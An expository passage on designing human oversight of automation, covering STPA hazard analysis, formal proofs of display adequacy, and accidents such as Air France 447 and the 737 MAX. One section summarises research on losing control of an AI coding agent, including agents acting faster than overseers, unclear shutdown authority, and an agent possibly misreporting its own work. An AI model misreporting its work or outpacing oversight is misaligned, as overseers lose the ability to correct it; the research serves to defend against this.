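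The late command also shows how analysts can calculate a time limit. If the picture shows a length s of empty corridor and people walk at speed v, somebody outside the picture could reach the gap in a time of s/v. With 6 metres of empty corridor and a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, this takes 5 seconds, and a supervisor with twelve robots will seldom answer that quickly.

Demanding faster answers is therefore unrealistic, so the designer should instead change what "proceed" means. The supervisor confirms only that the gap is wide enough, and the robot checks for people at the moment it moves. The earlier lists included the same command but left unclear who was responsible for that check.

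The command can also be lost or arrive late. If the wireless link drops the command near a lift, the robot keeps waiting while the supervisor thinks it is moving. Leveson and Thomas describe this as a common flaw, in which a controller assumes an earlier command worked because no feedback shows otherwise. The robot should therefore acknowledge the command and report when it starts to move. If the network stores the command and delivers it two minutes later, the robot may act on an outdated judgement, so each "proceed" command also needs an expiry time.

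STPA also covers what the system does by default when the supervisor doesn't respond, because a command not given is one of STPA's four types of unsafe control action. The three-minute wait that suited the chilled medicine is too long if a patient needs the corridor in one minute.

### Why a driver might not brake

Basic Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) models a person like any other controller. France's thesis *Engineering for humans* points out that this gives analysts little guidance on why people behave as they do. Thornberry, in *Extending the human controller methodology in systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, had earlier added two causes of unsafe actions: people may fail to detect or correctly interpret feedback, and the situation may invite the wrong action. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, extended the method further to help analysts understand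 why an unsafe action may seem appropriate to the person taking it.

In *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, a collaboration between General Motors and MIT, Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the extension using the example of a driver who does not brake when an automatic parking system fails to react to an obstacle. Analysts consider what the driver believes about the system's state and behaviour and about the surroundings, then how those beliefs arose and how the driver chose what to do. The table pairs the team's examples with exchanges that might help.

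| Where the problem lies | Example | Exchange that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the system's state | The driver thinks the system is on, but it has switched itself off | A signal whenever the mode changes automatically |
| Belief about the system's behaviour | The driver thinks the system will brake | A signal that shows whether the system has detected the obstacle |
| Belief about the surroundings | The driver sees the obstacle but does not know it is in the car's path | A picture with the planned path drawn on it |
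| Choice of action | The driver understands the situation but does not know the brake pedal works while the system is on | An instruction before first use |

A driver may wrongly believe that the system is still on because they did not notice it switch itself off, or because they noticed the change but did not understand it. A louder signal helps only in the first case. Thomas (2018), in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*, describes another cause, in which the driver briefly grabs the steering wheel and does not realise that this has turned the system off.

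Green and colleagues also distinguish a driver who believes the path is clear from one who knows he does not know whether it is. The second driver may look before continuing, so a display that marks an area as unchecked could be safer than one that leaves it blank.

Information about an obstacle does not help a driver who already knows about it and is waiting for the car to act. This limits what can be derived from the supervisor's information needs, because a person can understand the situation accurately and still choose the wrong command.

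The team compared four versions of the parking system, each of which automated more of the task than the last.

| What the system controls | Unsafe actions by the driver | Unsafe actions by the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 42 | 5 |
| Steering and braking | 41 | 13 |
| Steering, braking, gear selection and acceleration | 38 | 28 |
| All of these, plus detecting and responding to obstacles | 44 | 28 |

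Automation added possible unsafe actions by the computer but removed hardly any by the driver. Drivers who no longer steer or brake must still monitor the system and intervene, as the pilots in the Georgia Tech simulation did. The counts don't measure how likely or severe each error is, so the most automated version is not necessarily the most dangerous.

A designer can sometimes make an exchange less important by choosing a safer default. Thomas discusses drivers who get out of a car that is not in park. The US road safety regulator had criticised one gear lever design for giving drivers poor tactile and visual feedback about the selected gear. Audi used a similar lever, but its software applied the parking brake automatically when the driver got out.

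### Air France 447

France and Thomas applied their extension to how the pilots of Air France flight 447 controlled pitch, the angle of the aircraft's nose, as they tried to recover from a stall. The Airbus A330 fell into the Atlantic in 2009, killing everyone on board. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the crew of flight 447 mostly kept it raised. In STPA's terms, they did not give the nose-down command when the aircraft was stalled.

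All three kinds of belief help to explain this. As for the surroundings, the crew expected bad weather and mistook the aircraft's shaking for turbulence, according to Human Factors 101's *Air France Flight 447*. They also relied on a mental model of what the aircraft would stop them from doing. In normal mode, an A330's flight computers prevent the pilots from stalling it. But after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode without that protection. A pilot who had not registered the change would have been wrong about the aircraft's state, and therefore about how it would behave.

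The feedback made these beliefs harder to correct. When the measured speed became very low, the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning could start again when a pilot lowered the nose, so the right action could seem to cause the problem.

Two requirements for the exchanges follow. The aircraft must tell the crew when it no longer prevents stalls, since a crew under stress may not infer this from the name of a new mode. The stall warning must also not stop merely because its data have become unreliable. If the computers cannot determine whether the aircraft is still stalled, they should display that uncertainty.

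Salmon, Walker and Stanton, in *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, also analysed the crash as a failure of the whole system rather than of the pilots alone. The case is good evidence that the extension can organise an explanation, but weaker evidence that analysts would have found these scenarios beforehand, because France and Thomas already knew how the flight had ended.

### Stopping an AI coding agent

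*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that develops it. The paper defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The researchers had no access to a company's internal data, so they modelled a generic developer from public documents.

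The control structure has three controllers: a safety and security oversight team, the software engineers, and the agent, which changes the company's code. The engineers can send the agent instructions by chat, change its permissions or shut down the running copy ("kill instance"). The oversight team can also shut it down. The table lists the unsafe actions for an engineer's shutdown command.

| Type | Unsafe action |
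|---|---|
| Not given | The engineer does not shut the agent down when it has stopped responding to chat |
| Given | The engineer shuts it down while it is working normally |
| Too early | The engineer shuts it down before it is clear that it is unresponsive |
| Too late | The engineer shuts it down only after it has refused several commands |

For the oversight team, Carlucci and colleagues highlighted the risk of shutting the agent down only after it has produced harmful outputs. The team may recognise the problem but be delayed by the company's decision procedure, or the warning may wait in a queue before it reaches them. In both cases, the shutdown command works but arrives too late to prevent the harm.

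One of the eight hazards in the analysis is that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. The public documents suggest that a human reviews a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. If the agent continues with other work at one action every ten seconds, it takes another 180 actions in that time.

The corresponding safeguard is to detect the gap and either slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until the overseers catch up. This is a useful alternative to asking people to respond faster. Other safeguards limit the agent's permissions to what its current task requires, give human controllers access to unfiltered monitoring data, and keep it possible to shut the agent down and undo its changes at any time.

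In a separate analysis of the companies' published safety rules, Carlucci and colleagues found that the rules describe a command to pause or restrict a model's use but do not identify who can issue it. The rules do name an officer who can authorise temporary use before a full audit. Companies may have internally assigned the power to pause, but an outsider cannot check this.

Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice, and they left ranking them to companies with operational data. Their safeguards also rely on feedback about what the agent has done, and an agent could misreport its own work.

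Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, took a more general approach. They wrote prompts about AI for each part of the control loop, to help the people responsible for a system find ways they could lose control of it. They demonstrated the prompts on a system in which AI agents monitor chats for an intelligence agency. Their work does not fully cover systems that modify their own training or groups of agents, and they leave open whether the framework would apply to a superintelligence.

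Machine learning also complicates the last step of the analysis, because a trained neural network, unlike ordinary software, has no written rules that an analyst can check for mistakes. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps of STPA for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

### Cost, judgement and completeness

STPA can take a lot of work. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculated that a small system with 5 components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 loss scenarios. At 15 minutes each, the scenarios alone would take a team 80 hours.

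Raeisdanaei and colleagues call this growth potentially exponential, but it is linear in their own calculation. With four types of unsafe action per command and four kinds of scenario for each, n commands give 4n unsafe actions and 16n scenarios. The number of situations is the larger problem. A command may be unsafe in several situations of the same type, or in none. If k yes-or-no conditions matter, such as whether a ward is closed or a patient is nearby, each command has 2ᵏ combinations to consider, or 1,024 for ten conditions.

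Raeisdanaei and colleagues propose that engineers identify the hazards and draw the control structure, then have a language model draft the unsafe actions and scenarios for them to review. They cite two earlier evaluations in which about half or fewer of a model's outputs were correct. Newer models may well do better. But engineers reviewing a draft mainly catch wrong entries, and may still overlook what the model left out.

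The results also depend on the analysts. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that others working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which open judgements to inspection but don't eliminate them. Some differences matter little, such as mislabelling a command as feedback, because the search for scenarios should still reveal what happens when it is late. Forgetting a hazard is more serious, because the analysts will not look for the unsafe actions that lead to it. Two teams could work separately and compare their lists of hazards, but this would roughly double the work.

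Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe action as "provably complete". This means that every unsafe command fits one of the types, but analysts may still miss situations in which a command is unsafe. The handbook reports that, in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. For these comparisons it mainly cites presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method.

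In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) concedes that very few scientific studies have compared STPA with HAZOP, the hazard and operability study. In a HAZOP, which is common in the process industries, a team examines how conditions such as flow could deviate from the design. Many of the published comparisons of the two methods used simple examples or STPA teams with little experience.

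Leveson considers a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison. An experienced HAZOP team analysed the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it started operating and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire then analysed the same system, using only information from before it started operating. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, but only the STPA team identified the causes of the fire and the necessary corrections. It also found missing feedback, conflicting commands and operators' wrong assumptions about the automation.

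The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time, so it used less than a quarter of the person-hours. Leveson still calls for proper cost comparisons with HAZOP.

The choice of plant also favoured STPA, because the HAZOP team had already missed the cause of the fire and STPA could do no worse on that test. A fairer comparison would include accidents chosen without regard to which method had missed them. The study shows that STPA can find a real and costly gap in the exchanges after experts using HAZOP had overlooked it, but not how often STPA leaves such gaps itself.

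Harel (2026) objects in *STPD* that STPA assumes designers can identify most hazardous scenarios in advance. Leveson's approach partly addresses this by having engineers record the assumptions behind an analysis and watch for changes that invalidate them. For example, the hospital might assume that no robot needs to enter an operating theatre, then repeat the analysis if that changes. Recording assumptions doesn't help with a combination of conditions that nobody considered, but a computer can check every combination if engineers can describe the machine as a limited set of states and transitions.

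## Proving that a display carries enough information

For a machine with a limited set of states and transitions, designers can prove whether a display gives the supervisor enough information. They search a model of the machine for two situations that the supervisor needs to treat differently but cannot tell apart.

Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, imagine a designer who saves money by giving an aircraft a single "wheels up" light. When the light is off, the wheels could be locked down or still moving. The pilot may land only if they are locked down, but the cockpit looks the same in both cases. Neither training nor concentration will help her tell them apart, so the designer has to change the display.

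### Histories that look alike

The mathematics comes from discrete-event control theory, which deals with systems whose state changes at distinct events, such as a machine breaking down or a packet arriving. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham introduced it in 1982, to little enthusiasm. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that an anonymous reviewer said finite automata "have no place in control engineering".

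In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham describe a machine as something that generates sequences of events. A supervisor watches the events and can prevent some of them. This supervisor is usually a program, but much of the reasoning also applies to a person who sees the machine only through a screen.

Let L be the set of all event sequences the machine can produce, and K the set of acceptable ones. If a sequence belongs to either set, so do all its prefixes. Let P(s) be what the supervisor sees of a sequence s, and let sσ be s followed by the event σ.

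- **Controllable:** K is controllable if, whenever s is in K and an event u that the supervisor cannot prevent may follow it, su is also in K.
- **Observable:** K is observable if, whenever s and s′ are in K, P(s) = P(s′), sσ is in K and s′σ is in L, s′σ is also in K.

A supervisor that relies only on what it sees can produce exactly the behaviour in K if and only if K contains at least one sequence and is both controllable and observable. Wonham and colleagues credit this result to Lin and Wonham and to a second group, both in 1988.

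Controllability can fail in the hypothetical hospital. Suppose K contains only histories in which no robot is ever inside a closed ward. The infection-control team can close a ward at any time, even when a robot is in it. An acceptable history can therefore become unacceptable through an event that the supervisor cannot prevent, and a better display would not change that. The hospital could let the supervisor delay a closure until the robot has left, or relax the rule to give the robot a minute to leave.

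Observability fails if the robots carry both clean and infectious linen but the screen shows only "linen loaded". Clean linen is allowed in the ward for newborns, but infectious linen is not. The supervisor sees the same message after either kind of loading, so she must give the same command. If she permits entry, infectious linen could reach the newborns, and if she forbids it, the clean linen never arrives. No rule for choosing commands avoids both outcomes, which proves that observability is necessary.

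A failure of controllability thus points to a missing command, and a failure of observability to a missing report. Observability has a narrower meaning in control theory than in coactive design. It means being able to tell situations apart when the difference affects which events should be allowed. A display can therefore omit events that never affect that decision, but it must show every distinction that does, no matter how many other readings it includes.

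### Paying for missing information with caution

A supervisor who lacks information can often keep a machine safe by restricting it more. Ramadge and Wonham describe two vehicles that travel one way along a four-section track and must never occupy the same section at the same time. The detectors miss one of the movements between sections. The computed solution holds the second vehicle at the station until the first has reached the fourth section. The second may then travel as far as the third section, where it is held until the first arrives. The vehicles never collide, but the second spends much of its time waiting.

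There may be several such compromises, with no single best one. The hospital with the ambiguous linen message could stop robots from carrying infectious linen and let them all into the newborn ward, or it could let them carry both clean and infectious linen and keep them all out. Either rule works with the existing screen. Letting robots carry both kinds but admitting only those with clean linen brings back the original problem.

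Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, devised a stricter test that always yields a single most permissive answer. It compares lookalike histories across a fixed reference set, including histories that a proposed compromise would rule out. If the reference set is the hospital's original rule, the test selects the second compromise, because the test does not allow the supervisor to resolve the ambiguity by banning infectious loads. A unique answer is convenient for computation, but it is not necessarily the best policy, and the hospital might well prefer the first compromise. Cai and colleagues suggest their method for systems where sensors are too expensive or might fail. A designer could also use such results to judge how much a missing report matters, by comparing what the machine may do with and without it.

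### Checking what the user can predict

Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel developed a related test for human users. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, start from four descriptions:

- the machine, as a set of states and the events that move it between them;
- the task, as a division of those states into classes that the user must be able to tell apart;
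- the interface, as the list of events and modes the user can see;
- the user model, as the simplified account of the machine in the manual and training.

The user must know which class of states the machine is in now and which class it will enter after the next event, but she does not need to know its exact state. To check this, a computer runs the machine and the user model side by side through every combination of states they can reach together. It looks for error states, in which the user model indicates one class while the machine is in another, and for blocking states, in which the machine does something the user should see but the user model does not allow for it.

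Their main example is a vehicle transmission with three gears, low, medium and high, which the driver changes with a lever. Within each gear, the transmission moves automatically between internal modes that the driver does not select. Low gear has three modes, medium has two and high has three. Pushing the lever up from either of the first two low modes selects medium, but from the third it selects high.

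A display that shows only the gear is inadequate because a driver in low gear cannot predict what the lever will do. Heymann and Degani then tried a display with two versions of "low", one for each result of moving the lever. The check still found an error state. After one automatic shift up, the user model has moved to the second version of "low" and predicts high gear, but the machine is only in its second low mode, so the lever selects medium.

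Heymann and Degani describe a similar problem with an airliner's autopilot, in which a pilot enters a command and cannot tell whether the aircraft will climb or level off. Their earlier work on verification included a case study of a commercial aircraft's autopilot. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews how such proofs have been used more widely to find combinations of machine conditions and human actions that could lead to failures. Researchers have also checked models of commercial medical devices against requirements based on draft documents from the US Food and Drug Administration.

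### Finding the smallest adequate display

Showing the driver all eight modes would be adequate, but she would also have to track modes that don't matter. Designers could test simpler displays one at a time, but they might not find the simplest one. Heymann and Degani's algorithm instead starts from the full machine and merges states that the user never needs to tell apart for the task.

1. List every pair of states.
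2. Mark a pair as incompatible if its two states belong to different classes.
3. Mark a pair as incompatible if the same event can occur in both states and leads to a pair that is already marked.
4. Repeat the third step until it adds no more marks.
5. Form the largest possible groups in which no pair is marked, and choose enough groups to include every state, with none to spare.

Each group becomes one state of the user model and one indication on the display. The display can then omit any event that never changes the user model's state, and use one signal for several events that always have the same effect.

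For the transmission, 24 of the 28 pairs of modes are incompatible. The two medium modes merge into one and the three high modes into another, but the three low modes stay separate, so the driver needs five indications. The first two low modes must stay separate even though the lever has the same effect in both. One automatic shift takes the first to the second and the second to the third, and the lever then selects different gears. A driver who could not tell the first two apart would not know, after that shift, which gear the lever would select.

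Heymann and Degani also reduced an abstract machine with nine states and 25 transitions to five states and 16 transitions. One of the nine states belonged to two groups, so groups can overlap. Some machines have several irreducible user models, and the designer must choose between them by another criterion, such as ease of understanding. Heymann and Degani acknowledge that the reduced models are not always intuitive, because the algorithm groups states by their consequences rather than by anything a user would recognise.

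### Four signals for a delivery robot

A simplified hospital robot has five states: moving on its route, moving on a detour, waiting until somebody answers, waiting for a countdown to end before proceeding by itself, and faulty. The robot waits for an answer at a bed, which may have a patient in it, but at an unattended trolley it waits 30 seconds and then squeezes past. The table shows the state that follows each event, and a dash means the event cannot occur.

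| Event | Route | Detour | Waiting | Countdown | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot meets a bed | Waiting | Waiting | – | – | – |
| The robot meets a trolley | Countdown | Countdown | – | – | – |
| 30 seconds pass without a command | Route | Detour | Waiting | Route | Faulty |
| The supervisor sends "go" | Route | Detour | Route | Route | Faulty |
| The supervisor sends "detour" | Detour | Detour | Detour | Detour | Faulty |
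| The supervisor sends "hold" | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Faulty |
| A fault occurs | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |

The supervisor's task is to know whether the robot is moving, stationary or faulty, and which of these it will be after the next event. A display with one light for each state doesn't carry enough information, because the "stationary" light is on both when the robot is waiting for an answer and when it is counting down to move. Suppose that light is on and a nurse calls to say that she is helping a patient past the robot. If the robot is waiting for an answer, the supervisor can leave it alone, but if a countdown is running, the supervisor has to send "hold" before it ends. The light won't go out until the robot starts to move, and by then the patient may be in front of it.

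The algorithm gives the same result. The five states form ten pairs, and eight combine different classes, so the second step marks them at once. Two pairs remain, the two moving states and the two stationary states. After 30 seconds, a robot that is waiting for an answer stays where it is, while a robot with a countdown starts moving. "Waiting" and "moving" are already incompatible, so the algorithm marks the stationary pair as well.

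The two moving states remain unmarked. Whether the robot meets a bed or a trolley, develops a fault, or receives "detour" or "hold" from the supervisor, its next state is the same from either one. If 30 seconds pass or she sends "go", it keeps moving in both cases. The designer can therefore merge the two states and use four signals: moving, waiting for an answer, waiting with a countdown, and faulty. Three signals are too few, because at least two of these conditions would have to share a signal and no two are compatible.

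The supervisor could use only the single waiting light if she sent "hold" to every robot that stops. Her robots would then be safe but slow, like the vehicle that waits at the station, and she would have to attend to every trolley in a corridor, sending commands that the fourth signal makes unnecessary.

The number of signals a display needs depends on the task. If a technician only needs to know whether the robot is faulty, two signals are enough. If the supervisor also has to tell a ward when its delivery will arrive, the detour matters and she needs all five. A proof that a display is adequate therefore holds only for the task it was checked against, and a hospital that gives its supervisor a new duty should run the check again.

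The result also depends on which events the engineer includes in each state, because the algorithm compares only events that can occur in both. An engineer might reasonably leave out the passing of 30 seconds for a robot waiting for an answer, since it doesn't affect the robot. The two stationary states would then appear compatible, and the single waiting light would pass the test. In 2007 Heymann and Degani added a condition that merged states must allow the same user commands, but it would not catch this mistake because the passage of time is not a command.

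### What an operator can know

Moses and Shamo analyse the problem using the logic of knowledge, which computer scientists had already applied to communication between machines. In their definition, an operator knows a fact at a given moment if the fact is true at every moment, in any possible history, when she would have the same information. If the display looks the same when the brake fluid is sufficient as when the fluid is low and the warning light has failed, the driver does not know that the fluid is sufficient, even if it is.

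They require a supervisor's knowledge to be sound and adequate. It is sound if everything she concludes from the display and her training is true. It is adequate if she always knows when the system is in an unacceptable state.

These requirements have been applied to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator entered the treatment data and then corrected it so quickly that the machine did not register the change. The screen showed the new values, but the machine used the old ones.

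Moses and Shamo compare two histories in which the operator does the same things and sees the same screen, but only in the first has the machine processed her correction before she starts the treatment. She believes in both cases that the machine is ready, and in the second she is wrong. Because the screen is the same in both, Moses and Shamo could prove that no training would have made her knowledge adequate. They propose a ready indication that appears only when the machine has processed the edited data, and they prove that this is enough.

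The proof assumes that the new indication is correct. But the original machine's software did not detect that the data had been edited, so it could still have displayed "ready" incorrectly. An adequate repair would also have to compare the values on the screen with those the machine is about to use, preferably by a separate route.

Another drawback of the usual logic of knowledge is that it implies people know everything that follows from what they already know. Moses and Shamo note that a chess player would then know the outcome after the first move. They therefore define a more limited kind of knowledge with three layers. The operator has the information on the display, such as a speed of 40 miles per hour. She draws some conclusions automatically, such as that 40 is more than the limit of 25. She can then apply one round of rules from her training, such as that speeding may lead to a fine.

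They prove that if the operator's knowledge is sound, a perfect reasoner with the same display would also know anything she knows in this limited way. A display is therefore definitely inadequate if even a perfect reasoner could not work out from it what the operator needs to know, but a display that passes this test may still require more reasoning than a busy supervisor can do.

### Where the proofs stop

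A proof is reliable only if the model behind it is accurate. Heymann and Degani take the description of the machine and the task as given and examine only the interface and the user model. For the Therac-25, engineers who modelled the machine as they intended it to work would probably have left out the state in which edited data remain unprocessed. The original screen could then have passed the check. Hazard analysis can help engineers find such omissions and correct the model before they check the display.

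Models also grow quickly as machines are added. Wonham and colleagues calculate that ten machines with five states each have about ten million combined states. Twelve of the simplified hospital robots would have 5¹², or about 244 million. If the robots never affect one another, the designer can check one robot and apply the result to all of them, but this doesn't work when two robots meet at the same gap. Researchers have used layered models and compact ways of storing states to manage this growth, but partial observation makes the problem harder. The time needed to check whether a rule is observable grows moderately with the number of states, while the time needed to construct the supervisor can grow exponentially.

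The basic models also ignore exact durations. Heymann and Degani left timed systems and systems with continuously changing quantities to later research. Their algorithm shows that the supervisor needs to know that a countdown is running, but a designer has to work out from how long she takes to respond whether she also needs to see how many seconds remain.

An AI agent poses a more basic problem, because nobody can usefully list its states. Its next action may depend on any detail of the text it has read, and two almost identical conversations can lead to different actions. Designers can still apply the method to the ordinary software around the agent, which grants permissions and carries out its actions. That software may have only a few states, such as running, waiting for approval, waiting with a time limit, and stopped. The robot's table applies to these almost unchanged, and it would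 show that "waiting for approval" and "will proceed in 30 seconds" need different signals. But everything the agent does while running remains a single state, which designers can divide only where the surrounding software can itself detect a difference, such as between reading a file and deleting one.

The remaining limits concern human memory, error and attention. In control theory, the supervisor bases each command on everything it has seen so far. A person might have to remember that a robot loaded infectious linen forty minutes ago, so a display that meets the mathematical condition may still need to keep that fact on the screen. Bolton's dissertation, *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling*, combines models of human error with automatic checks of the whole system, which can cover the kinds of mistake that an analyst includes in the model. Moses and Shamo assume that the display is clear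 and that the operator reads it correctly. These proofs treat every signal on the screen as received, but experiments with pilots have shown that people can overlook a mode indication in plain view.

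## Accidents in which supervisors misread the automation

When a supervisor fails to notice what a machine is doing, the machine may not have displayed the necessary information, or the supervisor may have overlooked it. Designers have to add missing information, whereas an airline or shipping company might respond to an oversight by training its crews or demanding closer attention. People disagree about which kind of failure occurred when the information was displayed in a form that hardly anyone would notice. Official accident reports help settle such disagreements because investigators reconstruct what the machine had detected, what it displayed and what the crew believed.

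### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error, in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), to the first hour of the voyage.

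About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's satellite navigation (GPS) antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position and its speed and heading since then. Dead reckoning did not correct for wind and current, so the estimated position followed the planned route while the ship drifted west. The receiver detected the loss of satellite data and produced four signals.

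| Signal | What became of it |
|---|---|
| A series of chirps lasting one second in total | The receiver stood in the chart room, so the officers at the main console probably could not hear them |
| The letters SOL (no satellite solution) and DR (dead reckoning) on the receiver's small screen | The officers apparently copied positions from this screen every hour without noticing the letters |
| A switch that could set off an external alarm | The installer had not connected an alarm to it |
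| A data flag that marked the position as invalid | The autopilot did not check the flag |

The flag was sent from one machine to another, and it failed because the two manufacturers had made different assumptions. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that any device using the data would check the flag. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or stop updating the position. The industry's data standard had no agreed way to report dead reckoning. The NTSB still criticised STN Atlas, because the company claimed compatibility with a standard that included the flag.

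The main console looked the same whether the positions came from satellites or were estimated. Unlike the small screen in the chart room, it would have failed the test for an adequate display.

The officers relied on a different alarm, which sounded when the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed readings and agreed however far the ship drifted, so the alarm could not sound. The alarm had usually sounded during earlier, brief GPS failures, so the officers had probably learned that silence meant the position was good.

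The ship also carried Loran-C, a radio navigation system based on transmitters on land, which showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. Near Bermuda, the officers expected the two systems to differ by up to a mile. If the autopilot had compared them and sounded an alarm when they differed by two miles, it would have warned the officers after roughly four hours, because the drift averaged about half a mile an hour. They would then have had more than a day to correct the course.

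The officers also missed chances to notice the error by ordinary seamanship. They had left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of zero. If they had set it to 3 metres, it might have warned them 40 minutes before the grounding. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where he expected the one that marks the shipping lane, and did not confirm which buoy it was. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had, because the GPS showed the ship on its route. Lookouts then reported red lights that are not normally visible from the lane, and later blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged these reports but took no action.

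This is strong evidence that the officers should have been more vigilant. But three officers had stood nine watches in turn, and neither they nor the captain had noticed the letters on the screen. The chief officer had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on the ship's bridge. If every user of a display misses the same message for more than a day, the designer should change the display, even if each user could have done better. The NTSB cited the officers' overreliance on the automation and the second officer's inaction as causes, along with poor design and inadequate training. It recommended alarms that continue until somebody silences them.

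### Thirty-three at Strasbourg

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain while descending towards Strasbourg, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. The aircraft was losing 3,300 feet a minute instead of about 800. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) could not establish why. Its investigators thought it quite probable that the crew had confused two modes of the autopilot or entered the wrong value, and very improbable that the control panel had malfunctioned.

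In one of these modes, the pilot enters the angle of the descent path, and in the other, the rate of descent. The pilot used the same knob for both, and the same window displayed the result. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as −3.3. A rate of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as −33, because the window left out the last two zeros. The captain had calculated during his briefing that the approach required 3.3 degrees. At a speed of 140 knots over the ground, this would have meant a descent of

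140 × 101.3 × tan 3.3° ≈ 820 feet a minute,

where 101.3 converts knots to feet per minute. The same two digits in the other mode gave a descent four times as fast.

If the pilots did confuse the modes, the autopilot received a valid command but no information about what they had meant by it. The window showed the active mode, but in letters about a third the size of the digits. A formal check would have passed this window because a decimal point and a label distinguish the two modes, even though a busy pilot might easily confuse them.

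Airbus taught pilots to select a value on the panel and then check it on the main flight display. That display showed the active mode but not the selected angle or rate, so the pilots could not check the number there. Another instrument, the flight director, showed centred bars, which normally mean that the aircraft is on its selected path. The aircraft was on that path because the autopilot was carrying out its command correctly, but the pilots could easily take the centred bars as confirmation that the command itself was right.

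The crew had other cues. The vertical speed indicator turned amber about 40 seconds before the impact and stayed that way. With 28 seconds left, the captain extended the airbrakes because the aircraft was flying too fast, but he apparently did not ask why its speed was rising. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway, after the controller's radar guidance had brought them in to one side of the approach path. They left out many of the call-outs the airline required, and the cockpit recording contains no sign that they checked their height at nine miles from the beacon against the chart.

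The investigators blamed poor checking between the two pilots and a display that suited normal situations but could not adequately warn a crew who had made an error. They said they could not prove that the layout had caused the crash. But the fault did not lie only with two pilots who worked badly together, because similar errors were common in A320 training and occurred often enough in service to matter. In two similar incidents, the crew realized that the aircraft was not in the descent mode they thought when they got a ground proximity warning, which alerts pilots that they are about to hit terrain.

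### The function missing from the 737 MAX manuals

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A function called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the air, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). That sensor gave false readings, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down although the aircraft was not about to stall.

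The pilots could feel the nose dropping and see the trim wheel turn, but they also had to deal with a stall warning and conflicting speed readings. They had no reason to suspect MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the manuals. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, says in a passage quoted by The Independent that this omission and the absence of MCAS from pilot training made it difficult for the crew to diagnose the problem and apply the right procedure.

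The aircraft had a second sensor, so its computers had the data to detect the fault. Boeing had designed a warning for disagreement between the two sensors, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. The pilots therefore received neither an explanation of MCAS before the flight nor a warning about the sensor during it.

The day before the accident, the same aircraft had the same kind of fault, and the crew landed safely with help from a third pilot who was travelling in the cockpit as a passenger. That flight is the best argument for blaming the pilots in the accident, because it showed that the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, switching off its electric motor, could stop MCAS even if nobody on board had heard of it. But the third pilot had no flying to do and could watch the whole cockpit, so the procedure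 may still be too much for a crew of two.

Boeing first responded by informing pilots, and in November 2018 it reminded them of the procedure. In March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed all 157 people on board. Its pilots switched off the stabiliser motor, but they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand at such high speed. After they restored power, MCAS acted again. US investigators argued that the crew's handling of the aircraft, including its speed, deserved more of the blame than the Ethiopian report gave it. Even so, the crash is evidence that telling people about a hazard may not be enough if they have only seconds to respond.

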